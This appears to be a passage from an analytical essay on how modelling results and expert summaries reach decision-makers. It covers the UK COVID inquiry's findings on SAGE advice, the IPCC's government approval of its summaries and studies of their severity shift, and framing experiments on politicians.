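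Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if the models, or the people who run them, are too similar. Leon Danon, another SPI-M-O participant, thought that modellers from Imperial and the London School dominated the group and that this made its advice less robust. Outside England, officials sometimes had no second estimate to compare. The Welsh government began by taking about 5% of the UK figures, and Scottish officials scaled down a UK-wide model from Imperial. An error in the UK figures would have carried over into the Welsh and Scottish ones, and the agreement between them could have been mistaken for confirmation.

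Northern Ireland's ministers depended on two advisers at the Department of Health, Michael McBride and Ian Young, and had no group to adapt SAGE's papers for them until late April 2020. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy First Minister, told the inquiry that she still didn't know whether the two had interpreted SAGE's work themselves or passed on the views of their UK counterparts. Arlene Foster, then First Minister, suggested that the department might have been reluctant to show ministers the raw material, but Hallett found no evidence that the politicians had asked for it.

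Hallett concludes that consensus worked well on balance, and that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long in a crisis. The argument about time may be weaker now, because a language model with access to every team's paper could probably list the disagreements quickly. A model working only from the minutes could not recover the missing opinions. Explaining the disagreements would be harder than listing them, because SPI-M-O found out why results differed by questioning the people who had produced them, and the answer was not necessarily in their papers.

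For future emergencies, Hallett wants the minutes to state how confident the group is, explain the causes of uncertainty and include a list of options. This would partly address Woolhouse's complaint, provided the list includes options that ministers have not already signalled they would accept.

### Scenarios that became predictions

The best-known British modelling of the pandemic is Imperial's *Report 9*, which Neil Ferguson and colleagues published on 16 March 2020. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government took no measures and people did not change their behaviour on their own, a scenario it called unlikely. A scenario more relevant to the decision assumed the best version of "mitigation", which would slow the epidemic without stopping it. This still led to about 250,000 deaths and far more patients than intensive care could treat. *Report 9* concluded that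 only suppression could avoid this, using much stricter measures that might have to continue until a vaccine was available. It did not estimate the economic cost of either strategy.

The estimate of 510,000 deaths became famous, but a summary that leads with it overstates what a lockdown achieves, because it compares lockdown with people living as normal during a catastrophe. Leading with the estimate of 250,000 instead compares lockdown with a policy that a government might have chosen.

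The first lockdown began on 23 March, a week after *Report 9*. The order of events can't show how much the report contributed, because Imperial's team had been modelling restrictions since before 5 March and other evidence about the virus was changing quickly.

A "reasonable worst-case" scenario describes the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. In January 2020, ministers adopted one with more than 800,000 deaths for planning. Modellers drafted new scenarios that autumn, and the government used them in public as part of its case for a second lockdown. Politicians and newspapers attacked the modellers when the outcome was different. But the scenarios assumed no countermeasures, so a lower death toll after a lockdown does not show that they were wrong.

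According to Whitty, nobody had presented the scenarios as predictions, but people often interpreted them that way. To try to prevent this, the modellers wrote explanatory documents for ministers, and two of them joined the government's COVID-19 taskforce part-time. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O with Medley, briefed journalists and answered officials' questions. Hallett found that the misunderstandings persisted throughout the pandemic. They might have been worse without these efforts, but labelling the scenarios accurately was not enough to prevent them.

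The inquiry has since faced a similar complaint about its own writing. In a GB News article, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse it of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. Ferguson's team had estimated that 23,000 fewer people would have died if lockdown had come a week earlier. Heneghan is hardly neutral, since he was one of the dissenting scientists Prime Minister Boris Johnson consulted in September 2020. But the two have a point about the wording, because "would have" doesn't convey that the estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved had that week gone differently. The inquiry itself warns, in its list of lessons, that models are not predictions.

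### The missing cost column

The invented table of three epidemic responses listed the cost of each option alongside the deaths. British ministers had no comparable list of costs in 2020. Economics was outside SAGE's remit, and the government set up no equivalent body for it. The BBC reported that SAGE also had no formal way to assess harm to mental health or education, and that specialists in infectious disease dominated it.

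Economic advice came mainly from the Treasury. It had modelled some individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' work, but it had no estimate of the jobs and output that would be lost with a lockdown or without one. Clare Lombardelli, then its chief economic adviser, explained that nobody knew how the virus would affect the economy or how people would behave, so economists had no reliable baseline. (Many people who fear infection will avoid restaurants even if the law lets them open.) Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's adviser, said that the Treasury could not and would not do the analysis. Hallett acknowledges the difficulty but thinks the Treasury was too confident in its own abilities. In October 2020, Johnson was still writing notes asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

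In September 2020, ministers were due to discuss a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing paper for Chancellor Rishi Sunak called the economic effects "catastrophic" and advised strong resistance. It did not analyse the economic effects of letting infections rise instead, so Sunak could not judge from it whether a circuit breaker would cost more than a longer lockdown later. The paper was open advocacy, written for one participant in an argument. But nobody in government had modelled the economic effects of a circuit breaker, so nobody else could supply the missing comparison.

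In January 2021, government departments received a simplified "toy" epidemic model that its designers meant for teaching, and the Treasury modified it. McLean had already found serious flaws in another Treasury model and had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to alter this one. She and a Downing Street adviser were concerned that officials might use it to make decisions.

The public saw an even less balanced picture. From spring 2020 the government published SAGE's advice but not the economic advice, although economic considerations strongly influenced its decisions that summer. Ministers added to the impression that policy was based on science alone by using some version of "following the science" at half of the 30 press conferences held in the month from 17 March.

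A standard format can still leave out important harms. On 26 March 2020, ministers decided to use a COVID-19 dashboard as the "single source of truth" in the prime minister's meetings and to discuss only the data on it. The dashboard gave each figure's source and the analysts' confidence in it, and made cherry-picking harder. But in the early months it had little on harms that were slow or hard to count, such as those to children who missed school, and ministers sometimes overlooked them. Hallett concludes that relying on the dashboard skewed the government's decisions.

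The Scottish government did better on this point. From April 2020 it considered four kinds of harm: direct harm from the virus, harm to other health care, harm to society and harm to the economy. Its cabinet still held that limiting the virus should always come first, because it believed this would shorten the other harms. Hallett calls the framework helpful but thinks the government's analysis of the last three harms could have been more sophisticated. The framework ensured that ministers considered each harm, but they could still lack a way to judge how much of one was worth accepting to avoid another.

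### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England had been publishing uncertain forecasts for decades before the pandemic, and readers misunderstood those too. Its main forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path that financial markets expected, even if the Bank's rate-setters disagreed. In November 2022, the forecast based on this assumption showed a two-year recession. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said at the time that rates would probably rise less than markets expected, and the Bank also published a version with lower rates and a milder recession. Many news reports nevertheless presented the two-year recession as the Bank's prediction.

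In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the Bank's request. He recommended that the Bank give its central forecast less prominence and publish alternative scenarios, which can show what might go wrong and how the Bank might respond. He also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations and conveyed little that it could not say more directly.

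The Bank has since made more use of scenarios. In May 2025, for example, it published one with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. Since late 2025, its minutes have included a statement from each member of the rate-setting committee, so readers can see disagreements of the kind that SAGE's minutes left out. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November still includes the inflation projections that the committee uses to set interest rates.

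A committee of nine that votes on one interest rate can easily publish each member's opinion. This would be much harder for SAGE, which drew on more than 350 scientists and had no vote to explain. Scenarios also have a weakness, since British press coverage in autumn 2020 suggests that people shown several may look for the most alarming one, whereas readers of a fan chart tend to look at the middle.

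### Clear advice that ministers did not follow

An inquiry with the power to demand documents can establish that nobody modelled an option or that a briefing lacked a comparison, but it will find it much harder to show that ministers would have acted differently if they had read a different text.

On 4 June 2020, SAGE advised that reducing the recommended distance between people from two metres to one carried two to ten times the risk. This is a relative risk, which means little without the starting level. A risk of one in a million is still small when multiplied by ten, unlike a risk of one in a hundred. A week later, Vallance wrote in a private note that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", though it isn't clear which figures they had been discussing. On 23 June, Johnson announced the reduction to one metre.

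The government's published review recorded the higher risk and weighed it against the severe economic cost of keeping people two metres apart. Even a prime minister who fully understood the confusing statistic might have made the same choice.

The scientific advice in October 2020 was plain. Vallance told the head of the civil service by email that cases would probably keep increasing under a proposed three-tier system of local restrictions. Vallance and Whitty also advised that the minimum measures in the top tier would not stop the epidemic growing where it was spreading fastest. Ministers introduced the system on 14 October anyway, and England's second national lockdown began on 5 November. The side with the better epidemic modelling lost the argument in October, when the other side had hardly any economic modelling. The wording of scientific advice can't have affected Eat Out to Help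 Out, that summer's restaurant discount scheme, because nobody consulted SAGE or Vallance before the announcement.

The scientists could rarely tell what effect their advice had. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SAGE's group on behaviour, told the inquiry that it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions SAGE's advice had affected. Vallance and Whitty had carefully avoided telling SAGE what ministers discussed in private, which protected its independence but left its members without feedback. By the time witnesses gave evidence, they knew how the pandemic had turned out, and many had their own conduct to defend. Their accounts of their own meetings are useful evidence, especially where documents support them, but their claims about what a better briefing would have changed are mostly speculation.

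## Climate summaries compared with the reports behind them

Anyone can compare a climate science summary with its source, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes both. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry, by contrast, needed emails and witnesses to find out what ministers' briefings had left out. The IPCC is a United Nations body whose members are governments. It appoints scientists to review published research, including the results of climate models. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming, and mitigation (ways to limit emissions).

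Each group's report is more than 1,000 pages long. A Summary for Policymakers condenses it to about 30, and few people outside the field read anything else. Scientists write a Technical Summary that falls between the two in length, and governments do not edit it line by line.

### How governments approve a summary

The IPCC's rules (2013) make the co-chairs of each working group responsible for the drafts. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how they put together a writing team, usually with two authors from each chapter. The team starts work while the main report is still in progress. Experts and governments comment on an early version, and governments then submit written comments on the final draft. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* puts the number of comments in the thousands.

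Delegates then meet the authors for about five days and often work through the last nights. A screen shows the text, and governments must agree on every line. They take harder passages into side meetings with the authors. More than 100 governments usually attend, but a few do most of the talking. By Hughes's count, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions in the latest cycle. However, *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026) examined two topics from that cycle and found that the balance changes with the subject.

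The authors' main power is to refuse changes that the underlying report doesn't support. According to the IPCC (2024), their participation ensures that every change is consistent with the report, and Hughes calls them the designated judges of this. One author recalled in ECO Magazine having to answer governments' comments and, where the language was unclear, suggest other wording that the report supported. The process protects factual accuracy well but coverage much less well, because authors can't make governments keep a true sentence. A determined delegation can object to one until the others give it up in order to finish.

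Scientists can keep a contested finding in a summary by preparing to defend it. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions in the summary on physical science. These references were the basis of the "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's work, reports that the chapter's authors had heard about the objections beforehand and made sure they could back up each sentence. The study also reports that the carbon budget was the last part of the summary that governments approved.

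Delegates also argue over single words. In 1995 they spent two days on whether human influence on the climate was "appreciable", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account appears in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. They settled on "discernible", which means only that scientists can detect the influence. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the statement that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. One suggestion was to delete "very", which would have lowered the stated minimum probability from 90% to 66% under the IPCC's definitions. The final text kept "very likely".

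Governments also add text. Summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments had grown by 17% to 53% by the time they were approved, according to Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. The mitigation summary in the sixth assessment grew from 31 pages to 53. Some additions make sentences more accurate or easier to follow, but others, such as putting "unabated" before every mention of fossil fuels, mostly make them harder to quote.

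### The figures removed in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the fifth assessment's summary on mitigation. The draft had figures that grouped countries by income. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, divided them into developed and developing countries and set emission targets only for the developed ones. Negotiators were working on what became the Paris Agreement, and a new grouping could affect which countries would have to cut emissions.

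Hughes reports that developed countries wanted to reconsider the old division along income lines, while some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep it. A side group met over three days without reaching agreement. Governments then deleted four figures and all related paragraphs.

In their written comments, both sides had already accused the draft of selective emphasis. The IPCC removed most countries' names, so Hughes sorted the comments by the positions they took. One commenter from the developed side complained that the summary omitted the role of Asian coal in rising global emissions. China's government objected that the draft concentrated on 2000 to 2010 and neglected the longer record and emissions per person.

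Another comment disputed the statement that developed countries "bear much of the causal responsibility" for climate change, on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48% of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2010. The two groups' total emissions were almost equal, but developed countries had less than a fifth of the world's population in 2010, so their 52% comes to more than four times as much per person, based on that year's population. Both comparisons are accurate, and the choice between them depends on what a reader thinks countries owe each other.

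Some of the report's authors were angry about the meeting. Robert Stavins, an economist who had coordinated the chapter on international cooperation, published an open letter saying that governments had also deleted about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He suggested that "Summary *by* Policymakers" would be a better title. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" because of its link to national commitments. They were more sympathetic to the governments, and argued that a way of presenting data can have political implications even if nobody disputes the data.

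The IPCC defends the process by saying that government endorsement gives its reports authority. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that governments don't usually question a summary in climate negotiations once they have approved it. This is a benefit, because scientists working alone might write a more complete summary that governments would find easier to dismiss. But the summary approved in 2014 left out the analysis of emissions by income group, which remained in the full report. A minister who read only the summary would have missed information that could have changed their view of a fair agreement.

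### A lean towards the severe end

It takes more than one dispute to tell whether summaries lean in a particular direction. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) looked for a pattern across all six assessments from 1990 to 2023. They compared the Technical Summary with the Summary for Policymakers, and the Summary for Policymakers with coverage in ten major American and British news outlets. This gave them about 114,000 pairs, each made up of a claim in a source and the matching claim in the text that drew on it.

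At both stages, the later text tended towards the more severe end of what its source reported but stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepted. The patterns were similar in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

Galiani and colleagues distinguish three ways a summary could shift from the report it describes. The most important is the choice of which figures to give from a reported range. For example, the sixth assessment gives a range of 0.28 to 1.01 metres for sea level rise by 2100. A summary shifts if it mentions only "as much as a metre" instead of reporting both ends. This counts as emphasis framing because nothing in the summary is false.

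Loss of uncertainty, where a writer drops a term such as "likely" and so states a probability as fact, contributed less. (Readers may misunderstand such terms even when writers keep them, as *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) argues about words like "unlikely".) The third possibility, that writers quote results only from the worst emissions scenarios, explained almost none of the shift.

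Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote *The Honest Broker* and is a persistent critic of the IPCC's use of extreme scenarios, gives more detail on the method in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*. Three language models, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the pairs. They rated shifts in severity on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no shift. The average shift between the two IPCC texts ranged from 4% to 13% of the maximum across assessments, peaking in 2007. News coverage added another 5% to 9%.

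These numbers are modest and hard to interpret. If the maximum score is +2, then 13% is an average of 0.26. That average could mean that 26 pairs in every 100 scored +1 and the rest scored 0. That average could also mean that 50 scored +1, 24 scored −1 and 26 scored 0, in which case the summary would be much less faithful. No one can convert the percentage into centimetres of sea level or degrees of warming.

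The total of 114,000 pairs may also lead readers to put too much confidence in the IPCC result. Six rounds of short summaries contain far fewer claims than the 116,000 newspaper articles in the study, so most of the pairs probably come from the second stage.

### How far to trust the scoring

Pielke reports that all three language models found a shift in the same direction, although Gemini's scores were lower than those of the other two. This agreement guards against a quirk of one model but not against an error that all three share. The newspaper result also held when the sample was changed, such as by leaving out *The Guardian*, which amplified the most, or by giving every outlet equal weight, so no single newspaper produced it.

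One possible shared error appears in Tamang (2025), *AI sees climate change as "hotter" than experts do*. Tamang took statements from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report, which gives a confidence level for each, and asked several GPT language models to rate their own confidence in them. The language models frequently overestimated the effects of climate change compared with the IPCC, and did so more when told to answer as a climate scientist.

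This may not affect Galiani and colleagues' scores, which depend on the gap between two texts. If a language model overrates every statement by the same amount, the gap doesn't change. But if it reacts more strongly to a short, plain sentence than to the same number in a technical paragraph, the scores would show a shift even when the summary is faithful, because a summary is nearly always shorter and plainer than its source.

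Researchers could test for this by giving the scorer short rewrites that keep the full range, which should score 0, or by swapping the source and the summary, which should reverse the sign. They could also have climate scientists score a sample without telling them which text came first. Pielke notes that the data files were not yet available and rightly treats the findings as preliminary.

A more basic limit is that Galiani and colleagues measured only how summaries present the claims they keep. A claim that governments delete has no match in the summary, so it forms no pair. The four figures removed in 2014 therefore could not have affected the score for that assessment.

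The IPCC's own procedures may also hide some of the shift. After governments approve a summary, authors may change the underlying report to make it consistent with the approved wording, and they have to list these changes in writing. A comparison of the published texts will miss any difference these edits removed, so the lists are worth checking.

Pielke's main objection is that the scoring counts a choice of scenario as a choice of magnitude. In the range of 0.28 to 1.01 metres, the lower end comes from a scenario with very low emissions and the upper end from one with very high emissions. A writer who picks the upper end has therefore also picked a scenario, even without naming it. The objection is sound for ranges like this one, but it doesn't apply to a range within a single scenario.

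The distinction has become more important since researchers moved away from using the highest scenario, SSP5-8.5, as their central worst case. Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* explains that the world has not followed that scenario's path of extreme fossil fuel use. Media Matters is a campaign group, and its main complaint is about commentators who used the change to attack climate science in general. The finding that scenario choice explains "almost none" of the shift therefore shows only that writers seldom single out the worst scenario openly.

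### The case that the IPCC is too cautious

An older criticism is that the IPCC understates the danger. In 2007 the climate scientist James Hansen argued that "scientific reticence" kept researchers from stating alarming conclusions as strongly as the evidence allowed, especially about sea level. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Pielke believes the new results refute both arguments.

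Hansen and Brysse compare what scientists report with what the evidence warrants, whereas Galiani and colleagues compare a summary with a longer text by the same organization. Suppose the evidence supports a sea level rise of 40 to 120 centimetres, but cautious authors put 30 to 80 in the Technical Summary, and the Summary for Policymakers then gives "up to 80". The summary has shifted towards the severe end of its source but still understates the upper end of the evidence by 40 centimetres. The results from Galiani and colleagues therefore count only against the narrower idea that authors become more reticent when they condense their own reports.

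Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted the terms for confidence and likelihood in the physical science report of the IPCC's fifth assessment. The average confidence was "medium" and the average likelihood was only "likely" (or, for improbable outcomes, "unlikely"). They call this tone "remarkably conservative" and attribute it partly to the IPCC's guidance and partly to exposure to political disputes. But medium confidence is the right rating for a finding with medium support. To show that the IPCC was too cautious, someone would have to check whether its findings proved correct. If nearly all of those rated at medium confidence did, the ratings were probably too low.

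Evidence from inside the IPCC process also suggests that its wording tends to be cautious. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of an IPCC health chapter, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements because of critical comments during the many rounds of review. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland tried to have the summary of the 2023 synthesis report identify fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was not included. EcoWatch relied on the only media outlet allowed to observe the approval meeting.

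The claims that remain can still lean towards severity. If a government gets the two most unwelcome of ten findings deleted and the writers stress the upper end of the other eight, the scoring will show a shift towards the severe end, even though the summary as a whole may be less alarming than its source.

Not all governments want milder language. During the sixth assessment, small Caribbean states often supported the authors and stressed the urgency of action, while Saudi Arabia tried to soften statements about cutting emissions. Since Galiani and colleagues compare finished texts, they can't tell whether the lean came from the scientists' draft or the delegates' changes. The IPCC publishes the drafts it sends out for review, so somebody could score the draft and the approved version separately. If the draft leaned as far as the final text, the delegates would not be the cause.

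### An imperfect standard for AI summaries

If a test of AI summaries of climate reports treated the approved Summary for Policymakers as the correct answer, an AI system would lose nothing by leaving out what the experts left out, as with any test based on experts' summaries. It could even lose marks for including something they omitted, such as emissions by income group in a summary of the 2014 mitigation report. A summary that copied the IPCC's emphasis on the upper ends of ranges would score well.

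It would be fairer to compare the AI summary and the government-approved summary with the same source on the same scale. If an AI summary of the 2007 assessment scored 10% on severity, it would lean towards the severe end, but slightly less than the text that governments approved, which scored 13%. An auditor would also need to list what each summary left out. The language model that wrote a summary should preferably not score it, since it may not detect its own slant. Buck and colleagues foresee AI re-analysis of how far IPCC summaries depart from the underlying reports, and Galiani and colleagues have in effect begun it.

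Omissions by the IPCC are more likely to be noticed than those by a language model. Governments with opposing interests fought over the 2014 figures, observers recorded the deletion, and the authors complained in public. If a language model had left out the same figures, quite possibly nobody would have noticed.

A severity score also does not show whether the shift misleads readers. That depends on the decision they face, as it did with the two epidemic briefs. Stressing the upper end may suit a city planning a sea wall but mislead a finance ministry that wants the most likely cost of damage. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers what they believed after reading each version.

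Governments behave as if the reports matter. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’* (2026). Tracing a particular passage to a policy is much harder. Hughes recounts the history of the "Bali Box", a proposal for sharing emission cuts between developed and developing countries. Negotiators found it on page 776 of the full mitigation report, and it influenced the discussion at the 2007 climate talks in Bali before they rejected it.

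## Framing experiments on politicians and officials

A government makes each decision only once, so nobody can see how a different text would have changed it. Experimenters instead divide politicians into groups at random and give each group a different wording of the same facts. If the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. The drawback is that the politicians are deciding about an imaginary crisis.

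### The disease problem

Most of these experiments adapt a question from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). In the question, the United States expects an unusual disease to kill 600 people and has to choose between two programmes. Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia each read one of two versions, and both told them to treat the estimates as exact.

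| Version | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

Both versions describe the same programmes. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The gamble also saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, so the two programmes differ only in their risk. Either choice is reasonable, but it shouldn't depend on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

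Under prospect theory, the wording changes people's choices because they judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further life adds less to the feeling than the one before. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone dies, and "die" suggests one at which everyone lives. Suppose the feeling grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option looks better. Losing 400 people for certain feels like a loss of 20, while a two-in-three chance of losing 600 feels like a loss of 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

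Tversky and Kahneman also describe a less famous effect that may matter more for model results, because scenarios are conditional. Most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100, which is sensible, since the average losses are 7.5 and 8 lives. In another version, lives were at risk only if a particular virus was carrying the disease, which had a probability of 10%. In that case, 75 people would certainly die under one programme, and there was an 80% chance that 100 would die under the other. The overall risks had not changed, but people now preferred the second programme, because they compared the programmes as if the virus were already there.

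A brief that gives deaths only for a scenario with fast immune escape could have the same effect on a minister who never asks how likely fast escape is. Wording can also hide the condition completely. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, a vaccine cut the risk of infection from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when it was described as effective in half of cases than as fully effective against one of two equally common strains.

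### Members of parliament

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, put the disease problem to members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give the results for 154 of them. In the "saved" version 41% chose the gamble, and in the "die" version 80% did. Among 1,557 citizens of the same countries, the figures were 36% and 71%. The "die" wording therefore raised the share choosing the gamble by 39 percentage points among MPs and 35 among citizens. That difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that experience in office reduced the effect.

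Each MP read only one version, but if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least 39% of the MPs would have chosen differently had they read the other. The effect was large in Canada (34% and 79%) and Belgium (41% and 83%). It was smaller in Israel (53% and 69%), but only 29 Israeli MPs took part, too few to tell whether they really were harder to influence.

Studies in other parliaments have found the same result. Weinberg (2023), in *Feelings of trust, distrust and risky decision-making in political office*, surveyed 128 MPs in the UK, Canada and South Africa during the winter of 2020–21. Only 12% chose the gamble when the options were described as gains, compared with 58% when they were described as losses. The sample may be unusual, since only 6% of British MPs and 15% of Canadian ones completed the survey. The MPs had also spent most of a year governing through a real epidemic,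 which Weinberg suggests made them more sensitive to the risks. One Canadian MP explained, "I don't like to gamble with people's lives", but most MPs who read the loss version chose the gamble. Weinberg also reviews two smaller studies, of 46 Dutch MPs and 32 Spanish politicians, which found the same pattern.

These gaps are larger than the usual framing effect. Anton Kühberger pooled 136 papers in a 1998 meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If a choice would otherwise split evenly, an effect of that size means roughly 43% choose the gamble under one framing and 57% under the other. Steiger and Kühberger reanalysed the same papers in 2018, corrected for journals' preference for significant results, and got 0.52, or about 38% and 62%. The pooled experiments used many kinds of task besides the disease problem. An official who changes "lives saved" to "lives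 lost" in a real brief would probably move fewer readers than Sheffer and Weinberg did.

In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) tested whether having to answer to voters makes politicians more careful readers. They studied 440 local politicians in the United States, whose answers again depended on whether the wording described gains or losses. Some also read a version stressing that the decision was public and could affect an election. These politicians took more risks, but only if they planned to run again.

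A similar reminder had no clear effect on MPs in Belgium, Canada and Israel, of whom 54% chose the gamble with it and 60% without it. The Belgians became more cautious and the Canadians bolder, but both changes could be due to chance. The larger American sample is better evidence, and it suggests that the prospect of an election can change how much risk a politician will take, which is different from making the politician immune to wording.

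### Does "200 saved" mean exactly 200?

David Mandel argued in *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?* (2014) that many people read the numbers in the disease problem as minimums. "At least 200 people will be saved" allows for a better result than the gamble's average, while "at least 400 people will die" allows for a worse one. Someone who reads the options this way should prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, so switching is not irrational.

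Mandel tested the idea by stating that the numbers were exact, and the framing effect disappeared. When the text said "at least", the usual effect appeared. Most people who read the standard wording said they had understood the numbers as minimums.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing effects are robust to linguistic disambiguation*, clarified the numbers and still found that the frame changed people's choices. A 1993 experiment by Deborah Frisch, cited in *Choice in politics* (Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken, 2015), is also evidence against Mandel's reading, because the frame affected even people who agreed, on reflection, that they should treat the two versions the same. The "at least" reading probably explains some of the effect in some experiments, but not all of it.

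The dispute matters for judging the MPs, but much less for writing a brief. The wording has changed the decision whether a minister feels differently about the same number or has understood a different number. The simplest remedy in both cases is to write "200 of the 600 will live and 400 will die".

Mandel's argument does point to a difference between the disease problem and real model output. Tversky and Kahneman could call their estimates exact because the numbers were invented, but the estimate of 9,000 deaths averted in the American vaccination projections had a range that started at 4,000. A minister who reads "the policy will save 9,000 lives" as a minimum is seriously mistaken, and leaving out the range makes that mistake easier.

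### Budgets, jobs and party votes

Most decisions that depend on economic models are not about life and death. Kuehnhanss and colleagues wrote three economic versions of the disease problem, each offering a sure option and a gamble with the same average outcome. One concerned a €6 billion loan to a member of the European Union, another a trade agreement, and the third jobs in an industry about to open to competition. The researchers gave these versions and the disease problem itself to 127 students and professionals.

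For the bailout, 25% chose the gamble when the text described the money that would come back, and 65% did when it described the money lost. The shares were 30% and 49% for the trade agreement, and 22% and 48% for jobs. Describing losses raised the share choosing the gamble in all three cases, but produced a majority only for the bailout.

Knowledge of the subject didn't reliably reduce the effect of framing. Kuehnhanss and colleagues compared people who had at least five years of university study and some work experience with everyone else. The wording shifted the better-qualified group more on the bailout and the trade agreement, and less on jobs. That group had only 59 people, divided between two wordings, so the differences may be due to chance. The study is also weak evidence about government, because only a handful of its participants were public officials. Kühberger's meta-analysis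 suggests that experts may be somewhat less susceptible than students.

Kuehnhanss and colleagues also repeated an older experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, which resembles a line in an economic forecast more closely than the other experiments do. Participants chose between a policy that leads to 5% unemployment and one that leads to 10% unemployment but lower inflation. Unemployment is twice as high under the second policy, but the difference sounds much milder when described as a fall in employment from 95% to 90%. In the original experiment, 64% chose the policy with more jobs when they read unemployment rates, and 46% did when they read employment rates. The repeat found 53% and 44%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The framing effect may be weaker than it first appeared, or the new sample may have been too small to detect it.

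Weinberg's MPs also faced decisions about whether to speak on television in favour of a new protest movement and whether to vote for an economic package against their party's instructions. Here the gain and loss versions differed in whether things had been going better or worse than expected. The share choosing the risky option rose from 47% to 55% for the television appearance and from 33% to 38% for the vote, and neither increase was statistically significant. But with about 60 MPs reading each version, these results are also compatible with true gaps of 20 points.

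The MPs' comments suggest why the economic vote might be different. A South African MP wrote, "On whipped decisions, there is no choice", referring to votes on which the party tells its members what to do. When a party has already decided, the wording of the brief can do little to change an ordinary MP's vote, though it could still influence whoever writes the party's instructions.

In another experiment, Sheffer and colleagues described a government small-business loan programme that had not paid back all the money invested in it. In the scenario, officials asked for another $100 million, projecting that this would recover both the missing sum and the new money. Among the MPs, 84% agreed, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep investing because of money already spent.

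The MPs' votes may partly show how readily politicians accept a single projected figure from a government department, with no uncertainty range and no record of earlier projections. If the officials' projection is right, extending the programme is profitable, so a reader who trusts it should vote yes. The MPs were also no more willing to continue after a loss of $200 million than after one of $50 million, although anyone trying to recover past losses should have been more willing after the larger one. Adding an uncertainty range to half of the questionnaires would have been a simple way to test this explanation.

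### Words for probability and charts of projections

Climate summaries often state probabilities in words, such as "very likely", the IPCC's term for at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities sentences containing such terms conveyed. The answers were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely".

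Budescu and colleagues found that, across languages, printing numerical probabilities beside the verbal terms brought people's answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped them tell the terms apart. An earlier American study by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that interpretations also varied with people's opinions about climate change, so readers can interpret a vague term to fit what they already believe.

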